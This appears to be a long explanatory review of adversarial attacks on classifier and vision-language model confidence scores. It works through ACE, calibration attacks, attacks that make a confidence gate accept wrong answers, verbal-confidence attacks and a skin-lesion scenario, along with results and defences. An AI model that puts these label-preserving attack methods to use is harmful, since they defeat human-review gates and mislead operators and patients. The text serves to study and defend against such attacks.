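In selective prediction, a classifier answers when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise abstains or defers to a person. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. When the confidence scores are useful, abstaining lowers selective risk. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a small ResNet that is about 95 per cent accurate on all CIFAR-10 test images and 99.5 per cent accurate on the 80 per cent it is most confident about.

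Suppose a network classifies ten images and gets eight right. When its answers are ranked from most to least confident, the eighth and tenth are wrong. An attacker then changes the scores so that the two wrong answers have the highest confidence, without changing any of the ten labels.

| Coverage | Answers accepted | Selective risk before | Selective risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 0% | 100% |
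| 50% | 5 | 0% | 40% |
| 80% | 8 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 100% | 10 | 20% | 20% |

The area under the curve is the mean selective risk over all coverages. In this example it rises from 4.4 to 48.6 per cent. Random scores would give about 20 per cent, because they would spread the errors evenly through the ranking.

The curve depends only on the order of the scores. If every score were halved, an operator could halve the threshold and accept the same images, although the calibration error would be large. An attack can therefore damage either the ranking or the calibration without damaging the other.

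### The Attack on Confidence Estimation

Galil and El-Yaniv's Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE) tries to reverse the ranking, as in the example. The attacker supplies an image, its true label and a perturbation budget. The program then works as follows:

1. It computes the gradient of the softmax score of the predicted class with respect to the image, and keeps only the sign for each pixel value.
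2. If the prediction is right, it moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that lowers the score. If the prediction is wrong, it moves them in the direction that raises it.
3. It checks the label. If the label is unchanged, it returns the altered image.
4. If the label has changed, it halves the step and tries again, up to 15 times. If no step works, it returns the original image.

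The attack uses the fast gradient sign method with a different goal and adds a check on the label. The white-box version computes the gradient on the attacked network, while the black-box version computes it on a group of substitute networks and queries the attacked network only for its predicted labels.

Reordering two answers by confidence takes less change than flipping a label. For example, a right answer with a logit margin of 2.5 over its only rival has a confidence of 92 per cent, and a wrong answer with a margin of 1 has a confidence of 73 per cent. Lowering the first margin by 1.5 and raising the second by the same amount swaps the two scores, and any shift above 0.75 in each puts the wrong answer ahead. Flipping the right answer's label would take a shift of more than 2.5. With the average gradient assumed earlier for the goldfish photograph (0.02 per pixel value), a budget of 0.0005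 moves the margin by about 1.5. ACE can also succeed partially, because the ranking gets worse even if only one wrong answer overtakes one right answer.

The main obstacle is that the attacker must know which answers are wrong. That requires the true labels, which are what the classifier is supposed to predict. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that a second accurate model could estimate them, though it would probably share many of the first model's mistakes. They also point out that some attackers don't need the true labels. Someone trying to bankrupt a lender could raise the model's confidence in every "approve" and lower it in every "reject", regardless of which are correct.

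### Results on ImageNet

Galil and El-Yaniv tested ACE on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The budgets below are L-infinity limits on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, and the other figures are mean selective risks. The black-box tests used ten ResNet50 networks as substitutes.

| Attack | Budget | ResNet50 | EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% | 6.9% |
| White-box | 0.00005 | 8.6% | 8.1% |
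| White-box | 0.0005 | 26.9% | 29.2% |
| White-box | 0.005 | 55.5% | 55.3% |
| Black-box | 0.0005 | 14.2% | 7.9% |
| Black-box | 0.005 | 43.7% | 18.5% |
| Black-box | 0.05 | 45.7% | 30.1% |

Two reference points make these figures easier to read. Random scores would give a mean selective risk equal to the error rate e, which is 24.0 per cent for this ResNet50 and 22.3 per cent for EfficientNetB0. The worst possible ranking puts every error first. The selective risk is then 100 per cent until coverage reaches e, and e divided by the coverage after that, so its mean is

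worst mean selective risk = e × (1 + ln(1/e))

This comes to 58.2 per cent for ResNet50 and 55.8 per cent for EfficientNetB0. The scores were already worse than random with a white-box budget of 0.0005. The EfficientNetB0 ranking was within half a percentage point of the worst possible with a budget of 0.005.

These reference points also resolve a contradiction in the paper. Galil and El-Yaniv write in their introduction that about 20 per cent of the most confident predictions were wrong in the strongest EfficientNetB0 test. But according to the caption of their risk-coverage graph, a user who asked for only the 20 per cent most confident predictions would find almost all of them wrong. A mean selective risk of 55.3 per cent is possible only if the caption is right.

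Rounding to an ordinary 8-bit image would erase the smallest perturbations, a problem the panda picture also had. A change of 0.0005 is only about an eighth of a grey level. Even with a budget of 0.005, the halving left an average step of 0.0022 on ResNet50, or 0.6 of a grey level, so rounding would remove the perturbation from some images and enlarge it on others. These white-box results show how fragile the ranking is inside the network, but an attacker who has to submit image files would need somewhat larger changes.

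In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) limited perturbations to 2/255, or two grey levels, and measured calibration error over groups containing equal numbers of predictions. Their most damaging attack on an ordinary ResNet50 pushed probability away from the true class while leaving the predicted label unchanged. It raised the calibration error on ImageNet from 3.70 to 47.23 per cent. Another version raised confidence in every answer, right or wrong, and produced a calibration error of 23.72 per cent. A network with 76 per cent accuracy that was certain of every answer would have an error of about 24 per cent.

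The black-box results for ResNet50 overstate the attack's strength, because the substitutes had the same architecture as the target. EfficientNetB0 is the fairer test, and its mean selective risk rose to 18.5 per cent at a budget of 0.005, which is serious but still slightly better than random confidence scores would give. A larger budget did not always do more damage. On VGG-16, a black-box budget of 0.005 was more harmful than 0.05 at coverages above 60 per cent, possibly because ACE takes one long step along a gradient that is accurate only near the original image. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest taking several shorter steps instead.

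### Ensembles, dropout and a network trained to abstain

Operators can also estimate confidence by averaging the softmax scores of several separately trained networks. This helped ResNet50 against white-box attacks with a budget of 0.0005, where the mean selective risk reached 26.9 per cent for one network, 17.7 for three and 13.4 for ten. At a budget of 0.005, most of the advantage was gone, and ten networks together had a mean selective risk of 51 per cent. In black-box attacks on an ensemble of five at the same budget, substitute networks of other architectures raised the risk to 18.2 per cent, and other ResNet50 networks raised it to 27.9 per cent.

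Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times on the same image, switching off a random selection of units each time, and measures how uncertain the averaged prediction is. Galil and El-Yaniv tested this on MobileNetV2, a network built for phones, with 30 passes per image. A white-box attack with a budget of 0.005 gave a mean selective risk of 62.3 per cent, almost the same as the 62.5 per cent for the plain softmax score. This attack followed the softmax gradient of a single pass without dropout. Attacking the dropout measure directly gave a lower risk of 58.8 per cent. Under black-box attacks, the risk was slightly lower with dropout (21.3 per cent) than with plain softmax (23.7 per cent).

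SelectiveNet has a separate output that learns during training which images to reject. In tests on CIFAR-10, a version built on an 18-layer ResNet accepted 64.8 per cent of the images and was wrong on 0.12 per cent of those. After a white-box attack with a budget of 0.005, it was wrong on 7.96 per cent of the accepted images.

This result is close to the worst possible, though it is milder than the ImageNet figures. The network misclassified 5.17 per cent of all images and accepted 64.8 per cent, so if it had accepted all of its errors, the selective risk would have been 5.17/64.8, or 7.98 per cent. The attack therefore made the network accept nearly all the errors that its rejection component was meant to catch. In a version built on VGG-16, the selective risk rose from 0.67 to 8.29 per cent, out of a possible 8.30.

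Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked an EfficientNetB0 trained with AdvProp, a form of adversarial training. At a white-box budget of 0.0005, the training cut the mean selective risk from 29.2 to 14.5 per cent. At 0.005 it made little difference, with a risk of 57.0 per cent with the training and 55.3 without. They conclude that adversarial training gives no significant robustness, which fits the result at the larger budget but not at the smaller one. They suggest that such training focuses on the large changes that flip labels, and that training on smaller changes might work better.

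### Four attacks on calibration

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, set out to make the scores misleading as probabilities, again without changing any label. They describe four attacks:

- The underconfidence attack shrinks the gap between the probabilities of the predicted class and the runner-up.
- The overconfidence attack pushes the predicted class's probability towards 1.
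- The maximum miscalibration attack applies overconfidence to wrong answers and underconfidence to right ones, so it needs the true labels, as ACE does.
- The random confidence attack draws a target score at random for each image and pushes the confidence up or down towards it.

For their main results, they built all four on Square Attack, a black-box method that changes randomly placed square patches and keeps the changes that help. Square Attack needs the network's probabilities, whereas black-box ACE needs only labels. They allowed at most 1,000 iterations per image and a perturbation budget of 0.05, or nearly 13 grey levels. This budget is ten times the largest in ACE's white-box tests on softmax scores, so the experiments are better evidence that the attacks can control the score than of how little change this takes.

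They fine-tuned ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on each dataset and attacked 500 test images. These are the results on CIFAR-100, where ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 88.1 per cent and the transformer 93.5 per cent:

| Attack | ResNet-50: ECE | Mean confidence | Median queries | Transformer: ECE | Mean confidence | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 91.6% | – | 6.4% | 88.2% | – |
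| Underconfidence | 54.0% | 46.5% | 43 | 57.2% | 40.4% | 62 |
| Overconfidence | 12.4% | 99.6% | 1 | 4.3% | 97.4% | 511 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 60.6% | 50.2% | 42 | 61.6% | 43.1% | 63 |
| Random confidence | 55.8% | 51.4% | 43 | 54.9% | 47.1% | 70 |

The average query counts were 16 to 74 for ResNet-50 and 105 to 525 for the transformer. These figures are only a rough guide, because in a few places the paper reports an average less than half the median, which is impossible if both describe the same images.

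The overconfidence attack is dangerous to a system that accepts answers above a fixed confidence threshold. With ResNet-50's mean confidence at 99.6 per cent, a 90 per cent threshold would accept at least 95 per cent of its answers, and so more than half of its errors. The attacker doesn't need to know which answers are wrong. Yet the attack looks harmless when measured by calibration error, and it even improved the transformer's ECE because that network had been underconfident. An underconfidence attack would instead make the system send most of its cases to human reviewers.

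The overconfidence attack on ResNet-50 took a median of one query, probably because many images started above 99 per cent confidence, the level at which the attack stops. The median therefore doesn't show that confidence is easy to raise. For a better comparison, a separate experiment by Obadinma and colleagues took images with a confidence near 80 or 90 per cent and tried to raise or lower it by 10 percentage points. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, lowering confidence from 80 per cent took 6.5 queries on average and raising it took 9.8. From 90 per cent, lowering it took 8.5 and raising it took 36.5.

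The softmax function explains much of this difference. With only one rival class, lowering confidence from 80 to 70 per cent reduces the margin by 0.54 logits, while raising it from 80 to 90 per cent increases the margin by 0.81 logits, 1.5 times as much. The query counts have the same ratio. From 90 per cent, lowering confidence to 80 per cent takes a change of 0.81 logits, and raising it to 99 per cent takes 2.4.

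### The largest possible calibration error

The maximum miscalibration attack aims for the worst ECE that any set of scores could produce with the labels fixed. Let q be the network's accuracy and K the number of classes. Wrong answers make up a share 1 − q of the predictions. Their accuracy as a group is 0, so the largest gap between accuracy and confidence is 1, reached when their confidence is 1. Right answers make up a share q and have an accuracy of 1, so their confidence should be as low as possible. The predicted class can't have a probability below 1/K, because it would no longer be the highest. The gap for right answers is therefore at most 1 − 1/K, and

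largest ECE = (1 − q) × 1 + q × (1 − 1/K) = 1 − q/K

For an ImageNet network with q = 0.77 and K = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.00077, or 99.92 per cent. The network would still be right 77 per cent of the time, but its confidence scores would be almost as wrong as possible. An attack can approach this limit but not reach it, because at a confidence of exactly 1/K all the classes tie and the prediction is arbitrary.

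On CIFAR-100 the bound for ResNet-50 is 99.1 per cent, but the attack achieved only 60.6 per cent. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limited number of iterations, but their stopping rule is probably a bigger cause. The underconfidence part of the attack stops once the top two classes are within one percentage point of each other. If those two classes hold nearly all the probability, the confidence is then about 50 per cent. With every right answer at 50 per cent and every wrong one at 100, the ECE would be 1 − q/2, or 56 per cent. The measured 60.6 per cent is a little higher, which suggests that some of the probability went to other classes. Getting much closer to the bound would require an attack that raises many classes together, as Ozbulak and colleagues did with two.

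### A random score for each image

The random confidence attack is the only one of the four designed to reach a particular confidence score. In principle, this gives an attacker more control than Enhanced Targeted DeepFool, which sets only a minimum confidence. Obadinma and colleagues argue that the random confidence attack's scores would also look more ordinary than scores clustered near 50 or 100 per cent.

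The results suggest that the attack didn't stop at its target confidences. The printed algorithm ends the search only if the confidence exactly equals the random target, which almost never happens with a computed score. The search would then continue past the target until it had raised or lowered the confidence as far as it could.

The average confidences support this explanation. A target drawn evenly between 1 and 100 per cent falls below ResNet-50's average starting confidence about 91 or 92 per cent of the time. If the images with those lower targets ended at the underconfidence attack's average of 46.5 per cent and the rest at 99.6 per cent, the overall average would be 51 per cent. The measured average was 51.4 per cent. For the transformer, the same calculation gives 47 per cent, and the measured average was 47.1 per cent. If the search had stopped at each target, or at the lowest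 confidence it could reach, the averages should have been at least about 61 per cent for ResNet-50 and 58 per cent for the transformer. The attack therefore seems to have chosen at random whether to raise or lower confidence, then changed it as much as possible.

The experiment with 10-point changes is better evidence that an attacker can set a score to a chosen value, because there the program stopped as soon as the confidence reached or passed the goal. ResNet-50 images that started near 80 per cent ended at an average of 91.3 per cent when the goal was 90, and 67.9 when it was 70. The transformer's averages were 90.0 and 66.1. An attacker with access to the scores can get within a few points of the goal on average. The paper gives only averages, so individual images may have ended further away.

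### Why an accuracy check misses both attacks

ACE and the calibration attacks reject any perturbation that would change a predicted label, so accuracy stays the same. In the softmax tests on ImageNet, ResNet50's accuracy was 76.01 per cent without the attack and at every attack budget. An operator who tracked only accuracy would not notice that the most confident answers had become the least reliable.

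However, anyone who can measure accuracy already has the predictions and the true labels, and needs only the scores to compute the selective risk or the ECE. A large attack would show up immediately in those figures. Some warning signs don't require labels. Maximum miscalibration cut ResNet-50's mean confidence from 91.6 to 50.2 per cent, and with a fixed threshold the share of cases going to human reviewers would jump. A more careful attacker could raise the confidence of only the wrong answers. The mean confidence on that network could then rise by at most 8.4 points.

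Emde and colleagues point out that an attacker may want the operator to notice a sudden change in calibration. In safety-critical uses, such a change can lead the operator to take the system offline for investigation, which amounts to a denial-of-service attack.

Detectors that examine each image are another possible safeguard. Obadinma and colleagues tested three against attacks on ResNet-50. On CIFAR-100, a detector that looks for unusual frequencies in the image separated ordinary Square Attack images from clean ones with an AUROC of 1.00. For the overconfidence version of the attack, its AUROC was 0.52, barely better than guessing. The AUROC of a second detector, which compares the network's internal features with those of training images, fell from 0.998 to 0.78.

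How hard calibration attacks are to detect depends on how the attacker makes them. Obadinma and colleagues conclude that they are hard to detect, but when they built the overconfidence attack from gradients, the same two detectors reached 0.94 and 0.97.

### Defences

Obadinma and colleagues tested existing defences and two new ones against maximum miscalibration. These are the ECE figures for ResNet-50 after the attack. Caltech-101 contains about 9,000 photographs in 101 classes, and GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs.

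| Defence | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 39.7% | 41.9% |
| Temperature scaling | 64.3% | 34.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 43.1% | 7.9% | 16.0% |
| Adversarial training on calibration attacks | 50.4% | 26.4% | 32.4% |
| Adversarial Attack on Attackers | 22.5% | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| Compression scaling | 21.8% | 6.5% | 9.7% |

Temperature scaling helped little, as expected, since it fits a single number to unattacked images. The first of the new defences, adversarial training on calibration attacks, did worse than ordinary adversarial training on all three datasets, though it reduced accuracy less on CIFAR-100 (to 84.2 per cent, compared with 79.0). Its training examples may have been too weak. They came from a gradient-based version of the attacks that reached an ECE of only 18.7 per cent on CIFAR-100, because Obadinma and colleagues had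 discarded most of its changes to keep the labels from flipping.

Adversarial Attack on Attackers, an existing defense, slightly alters the model's logits to mislead attackers who search for a perturbation by querying the model. It has no obvious way to stop an attacker who builds the perturbation on a substitute network.

Compression scaling, the second new defence, had the lowest ECE after the attack in five of the six combinations of network and dataset. It divides the confidence range into 15 equal bins and moves all scores into the top three or four. With three bins, every score falls between 80 and 100 per cent. Since most answers are right, these high scores match the accuracy better than the low ones the attack produced.

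The low ECE is a misleading measure of protection. If the wrong answers all had confidence near 100 per cent after the attack on CIFAR-100, the right ones averaged about 43 per cent. Compression into the top three bins would raise that average to about 89 per cent and leave the wrong answers near 100. A system with a 90 per cent threshold would still reject a typical right answer and accept a typical wrong one. These figures imply an ECE of 21.9 per cent, close to the measured 21.8, so the wrong answers probably did keep their full confidence. Compression that preserves the order of the scores, as Obadinma and colleagues intend for most images, can't repair a risk-coverage curve.

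Adversarial training aimed at the label can also leave a network poorly calibrated. Emde and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet50 was far harder to miscalibrate on ImageNet than an ordinary one, but was worse calibrated before any attack. Their most effective attack raised its calibration error only from 9.03 to 13.54 per cent. When they raised its confidence on every answer, the error fell to 0.91 per cent, which means that the training had left the network underconfident.

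Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared many adversarial training methods as selective predictors. Several made networks more accurate under attack but worse at ranking their errors as uncertain, so that more of the remaining mistakes could get past a threshold. Their alternative trains the network to output an amount of evidence for each class. Adding 1 to each amount and dividing by the total gives the probabilities, so evidence of 8, 1 and 0 becomes 75, 17 and 8 per cent. During training, an attack searches for the perturbation that most distorts these amounts, and the network learns to keep them stable. If no amount (after adding 1) changes by more than about 10 per cent, no probability can change by more than about 22 per cent of its value. On CIFAR-10, Sournac and colleagues report a better combination of robustness and error ranking than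 earlier methods achieved. (Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, by contrast, teaches a network to lose confidence on attacked images.)

Emde and colleagues instead calculate how bad the scores could become. They start with a smoothed classifier, which combines its predictions on many noisy copies of an image. For each image, it can guarantee that no perturbation below a certain L2 size will change the label or move the confidence outside a known range. The operator can then find the worst Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and correctness, by taking the lowest possible confidence for every right answer and the highest for every wrong one. The worst ECE is harder to find because predictions can move between bins, so they approximate it with an optimisation program. An operator can use the results to see how far an attacker within that size limit could distort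 the scores, but they don't make any individual score more reliable. Attacks of the same kind also work on vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words.

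## A vision-language model that defers when unsure

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and writes an answer. In uses such as medical image analysis, an operator may not want every answer to go straight to the user. The operator can add a confidence gate, a form of selective prediction that accepts answers with a confidence score above a threshold and defers the rest to a person. According to *SIEVES* (2026), this is hard partly because the score has to rank answers to very different questions. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) adds that a gate gives a false sense of security if the score doesn't drop when the picture gets worse.

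Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues tested what happens when someone deliberately alters the image in their August 2026 preprint, *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*. They extended the idea behind the Attack on Confidence Estimation, which is to change the confidence without changing the prediction, from class labels to whole written answers.

### Reading confidence from a model that writes

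A vision-language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax turns these logits into probabilities. This study uses greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable token.

The simplest confidence score is the token probability, which combines the probabilities of the tokens in the answer.

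A second approach uses the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each token. Each list has between 2,048 and 3,840 numbers in the four models tested. The operator trains a probe, a small separate network, to predict from one of these lists whether the answer is right. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used two probes. P(IK) uses the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, and SAPLMA uses the hidden state at the last token of the answer.

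The program can also measure confidence by slightly disturbing the model's internal state and checking how stable the answer remains. The study includes one such measure and a variant that an attacker can optimize using gradients. The remaining two of its seven measures are a combination of the individual scores and a probe that uses only the features that determine which token the model writes.

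### The same answer with a different score

The attack is white-box, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 (eight grey levels), and can change only the picture. Afterwards the program saves the picture as an ordinary 8-bit image, runs the model again and compares the new answer with the old one, character by character. It discards the result if the answers differ, which removed only 41 of 12,000 questions. When the attack found no usable change, the picture kept its original score, which makes the attack look slightly weaker.

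An attacker can change the model's confidence without changing its answer because greedy decoding depends only on which token scores highest. The model writes "yes" whether that token leads "no" by 5 logits or by 1, but the token's probability is 99.3 per cent in the first case and 73 per cent in the second. Across the experiments, the attack changed the leading token's margin by an average of 1.6 to 7.2 logits without changing the text. The attacker has even more freedom when a probe reads confidence from the hidden states, since many different hidden states can lead to the same word.

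### Right and wrong answers change places

Khanmohammadi and colleagues used three sets of questions about pictures: GQA, VQAv2 and POPE, which consists of yes-or-no questions. For each of the twelve combinations of model and question set, they took 500 questions that the model answered correctly and 500 that it answered wrongly. A language model graded the answers, and its grades matched a human grader's on 99 per cent of a sample of 300.

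The results below are AUROCs for ranking right answers above wrong ones (0.5 is chance). Each range covers the three question sets. The first two result columns show medians over all seven measures, and the last shows medians over the two probes, P(IK) and SAPLMA.

| Model | Parameters | Before the attack | Attacker knows which answers are right | Attacker does not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 2 billion | 0.72–0.80 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.29–0.39 |
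| Molmo2 | 4 billion | 0.78–0.80 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.29–0.37 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 7 billion | 0.75–0.83 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.30–0.35 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0.73–0.77 | 0.01–0.09 | 0.36–0.43 |

An attacker who knows which answers are right lowers their scores and raises the scores of wrong ones. This drove the median to 0.09 or lower everywhere, meaning wrong answers almost always outranked right ones. Of the 84 combinations of measure, model and question set, 83 fell below 0.5.

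The exception was the probe restricted to answer-deciding features, on Molmo2 and POPE. It still had an AUROC of 0.520, down from 0.671. To find out why, Khanmohammadi and colleagues split the pairs of right and wrong answers into those with the same text and those with different text. If w is the share of pairs with the same text, then

AUROC = w × (AUROC on pairs with the same text) + (1 − w) × (AUROC on pairs with different text)

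Here, the calculation is 0.525 × 0.567 + 0.475 × 0.467 = 0.520. The attack could not reverse the order of the scores of identical answers as it did elsewhere, and pairs of identical answers make up about half of all pairs on yes-or-no questions. The same probe fell to 0.29 and 0.25 on Molmo2's other two question sets, where few answers have the same text. Even 0.520 is not clearly better than chance, because its confidence interval includes 0.5.

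An attacker who doesn't have the correct answers can use the model's own confidence instead, lowering scores that start high and raising scores that start low. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this only on P(IK) and SAPLMA, for which they had separate data to decide what counted as a high score. The AUROC fell below 0.5 in all 24 tests, to between 0.26 and 0.46.

This version is weaker because the attacker relies on the score, which is sometimes wrong. If a score has an AUROC of 0.80 and the attacker exactly reverses its ranking, the new AUROC is 0.20. A more informative score therefore also makes the attack stronger.

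An attacker who submits a picture often knows what it shows, and so knows the right answer. A person who sends an insurer a doctored photograph of a car, for example, knows whether the car is damaged. Khanmohammadi and colleagues' claim that a real attacker has no correctness labels is therefore too strong. It holds mainly for someone tampering with a large stream of other people's pictures.

### When a gate becomes worse than none

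Khanmohammadi and colleagues used the combined score for the gate. They set the threshold so that the gate accepted 10 per cent of wrong answers on unaltered pictures, and kept it there during the attack. They first tried pictures made to distort the token probability, without aiming at the gate. In the worst case, InternVL3.5 on POPE, the gate switched from rejecting to accepting 84.8 per cent of all wrong answers. (The paper's introduction calls this a share of the rejected wrong answers, but the results table defines it as a share of all wrong answers.) Accuracy among the accepted answers fell from 74.4 to 18.2 per cent.

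Half the answers in that test were wrong by design, whereas the model normally gets 89.5 per cent of POPE's questions right. To adjust for this, let p be the model's normal accuracy, r the share of right answers that the gate accepts and v the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

accuracy of accepted answers = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × v)

This is below p exactly when r is smaller than v. So whatever the model's normal accuracy, the accepted answers are less accurate than its answers as a whole whenever the gate accepts a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones.

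The reported rates imply that r was about 0.29 and v was 0.10 before the attack. Afterwards r was about 0.21 and v about 0.95, assuming that the wrong answers accepted before the attack were still accepted. For 1,000 ordinary POPE queries, with counts rounded, this gives:

| | Accepted | Right | Wrong | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 1,000 | 895 | 105 | 89.5% |
| Gate, no attack | 270 | 259 | 11 | 96.1% |
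| Gate, attack on token probability | 289 | 189 | 100 | 65.4% |
| Gate, attack aimed at the gate | 182 | 78 | 104 | 42.8% |

Even without an attacker, the gate makes people review many correct answers. It sends them 730 cases, and the model was right in 636 of those. Under the attack on token probability, it still defers 711 cases, but the model is wrong in only about 5 of them, so reviewers do nearly as much work and catch almost no errors.

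Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that such a gate can make the system worse than having no gate. This is true of the accuracy of accepted answers, but not of the number of wrong answers that get through, since a gate can't accept more wrong answers than the model produces. If the reviewers correct every deferred case, users receive 100 wrong answers with the attacked gate and 105 without a gate. The attacked gate does harm because reviewers have to check 711 cases to prevent about five errors, and because users trust an answer more when it has passed a check.

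The other combinations were mostly less extreme. Accuracy among accepted answers fell below the model's normal accuracy in 8 of the 12 combinations when the attack targeted token probability, and in all 12 when it targeted the gate. For InternVL3.5 on GQA, accuracy after the token-probability attack was 78.6 per cent, only slightly below the 79.8 per cent without a gate. For Gemma 3 on GQA, the gate still helped after that attack, with an accuracy of 90.1 per cent compared with 75.2 per cent without a gate, but accuracy fell to 56.5 per cent when the attack targeted the gate.

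These gate results assume an attacker who knows which answers are right. A rough calculation suggests that the loss of accuracy would be much smaller without that knowledge. If the attacker reversed every decision in the POPE example, the gate would accept the 730 answers it would otherwise have deferred. Of these, 636 are right, an accuracy of 87.1 per cent. This is slightly worse than having no gate, and the gate would accept 94 wrong answers instead of 11.

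### How far the score is separate from the answer

The paper's title claims that confidence is not a property of the answer. This is hardly surprising for token probability, which measures how far the chosen token leads the others, because that lead can differ even when the text is identical. The claim is more interesting for the probes, whose scores might have changed only because the probabilities of the tokens the model didn't write changed.

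Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this by also limiting how much the full set of token probabilities could change at each position. They measured the change by KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. With a limit of 0.2, the attack on SAPLMA kept 62 per cent of its effect on average, and the AUROC stayed below 0.5 in all twelve tests. With a limit of 0.05, it kept 36 per cent, and the AUROC returned above 0.5 in eight of the twelve.

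On Gemma 3, random noise of one grey level changes the probabilities by about 0.11, so the limit of 0.2 is strict. The attack still kept 83 to 93 per cent of its effect under that limit. This is good evidence that a probe's score can reverse while the model's output hardly changes, but it comes from one model and 120 questions per set. On the other three models, much of the effect seems to depend on changing the probabilities of tokens that the model doesn't output.

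Long answers are also harder to attack. When answers ran to about 90 tokens on most models, only 3 per cent of the attack's steps left the text intact. The two probes were not very informative before the attack, at 0.60 to 0.70. They still fell to between 0.38 and 0.43 on Gemma 3 and Molmo2, but stayed between 0.58 and 0.62 on the other two models. Token probability fell below 0.5 on all four. None of the properties that Khanmohammadi and colleagues examined, including size and usual answer length, explained why two models resisted.

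### Attempts to protect the score

Training new probes to resist the attack made them worse on unaltered pictures. On Gemma 3 and POPE, the most lightly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.865 on unaltered pictures and 0.061 on attacked ones. Stronger training raised the AUROC on attacked pictures to 0.385 but lowered it on unaltered ones to 0.629. No probe scored above 0.536 under attack. Khanmohammadi and colleagues retrained only the probes, so the attack could still change the model's hidden states. They did not test retraining the whole model.

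Re-saving the picture as a JPEG at quality 50, a fairly strong compression, cut the range over which the attack could move the P(IK) score by between a quarter and two thirds. It also damaged between 3 and 36 per cent of the model's answers. Averaging the score over noisy copies of the picture seemed to work, but when the attack took the noise into account, the AUROC fell to between 0.10 and 0.20 on the two models tested. Having a separately trained model check the answers helped only while the attacker could not probe that model.

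### Who could carry out the attack

The attacker needs the answering model's weights and control of the picture. The weights of all four models are public, so an operator who builds a product on one of them can't rely on secrecy. The attack on token probability harmed most of the gates without needing access to the operator's probes.

An attacker without the weights would have much less success. Pictures perturbed using Gemma 3 or LLaVA-OneVision lowered the AUROC of token probability by 0.44 to 0.76 on the same model, but by at most 0.05 on any other. One fixed perturbation added to every picture did no better than random noise, so the attacker has to compute a new one for each picture.

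Khanmohammadi and colleagues also say that close inspection reveals the changes in a minority of pictures. The mean structural similarity was 0.89, compared with 0.99 for Enhanced Targeted DeepFool on ResNet50. The results may not hold for models much larger than 12 billion parameters, the largest size they tested, or for scores that compare several answers to the same question, which they did not test.

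### Confidence stated in words

Some operators ask the model how confident it is, often because a commercial service provides no other measure of confidence. These stated scores can be poor even without an attack. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of vision-language models on brain scans, cites audits that found a mean stated confidence of 0.82 to 0.97 in wrong answers. In a test by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, Gemma 3's stated confidence on GQA had an AUROC of 0.554 before any attack, little better than guessing.

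The main evidence on attacks comes from text rather than images. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) tested how changes to the wording of questions affected the confidence that language models reported. The attacks swapped in synonyms, added typos, or moved and removed words, and kept the changes that lowered the reported confidence. The main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with 200 questions from each of three datasets.

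The attack that replaced, swapped and removed words lowered confidence on 42.5 per cent of the questions, by an average of 17.6 points where it worked and 7.6 points over all questions. In smaller tests on the more capable GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, the average drop was just under 5 points. Obadinma and Zhu also searched for a string of words that would lower confidence on any question when added to the model's standing instructions. On Llama-3-8B, such strings lowered average confidence by 10.3 points over all settings and by nearly 30 in the worst one, while random words lowered it by 0.3. Most of the defences they tried did not help, and some made matters worse.

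These attacks give less control than the attack on pictures. They only lower confidence, so they would mainly make a gate send more cases to people. They also often change the answer. The word-replacement attack changed 42 per cent of the right answers and 74 per cent of the wrong ones.

Text attacks that were not aimed at confidence produced a more worrying result for a gate. On a standard set of sentences altered to cause errors, the models became less accurate, but their stated confidence fell by at most 5 per cent.

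## What clinicians and vehicles do with a confident wrong label

A skin clinic could set a confidence threshold on its image classifier, as an operator can on a vision-language model, and have a dermatologist review the cases that fall below it. In a moving car there is no time for human review, so the software has to select which labels from the camera images to act on.

### Sorting skin lesions by confidence

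Suppose a ResNet50 labels photographs of skin lesions. The clinic accepts any label with a confidence of 0.90 or more and sends every other photograph to a dermatologist. An attacker alters 1,000 photographs of melanomas so that the network labels them all as harmless moles. The dermatologist sees all 1,000 if the attack sets the network's confidence in each label to 0.55, and none of them if it sets the confidence to 0.97.

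On the HAM10000 photographs, Enhanced Targeted DeepFool reached a mean confidence of 0.53 without a confidence floor and 0.97 with a floor of 0.95. Without the floor, at least 389 of the 1,000 photographs must score below the 0.90 threshold, because 612 photographs at 0.90 would already push the mean above 0.55. A mean of 0.97 alone could still leave almost 300 photographs below the threshold. With the floor at 0.95, however, the dermatologist would see only the failures, about 10 in 1,000 at the reported success rate of 99 per cent, assuming that all the successful photographs reached the floor.

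The harm also depends on which wrong label the attacker chooses. A cautious clinic would send every suspected melanoma to a dermatologist regardless of the score, so an attacker who makes the network label a mole as a melanoma gains nothing from high confidence. The dermatologist, who sees what looks like an ordinary picture of a mole, can correct the error. High confidence does the most harm when the network labels a melanoma as a harmless mole, because the photograph then never reaches a specialist.

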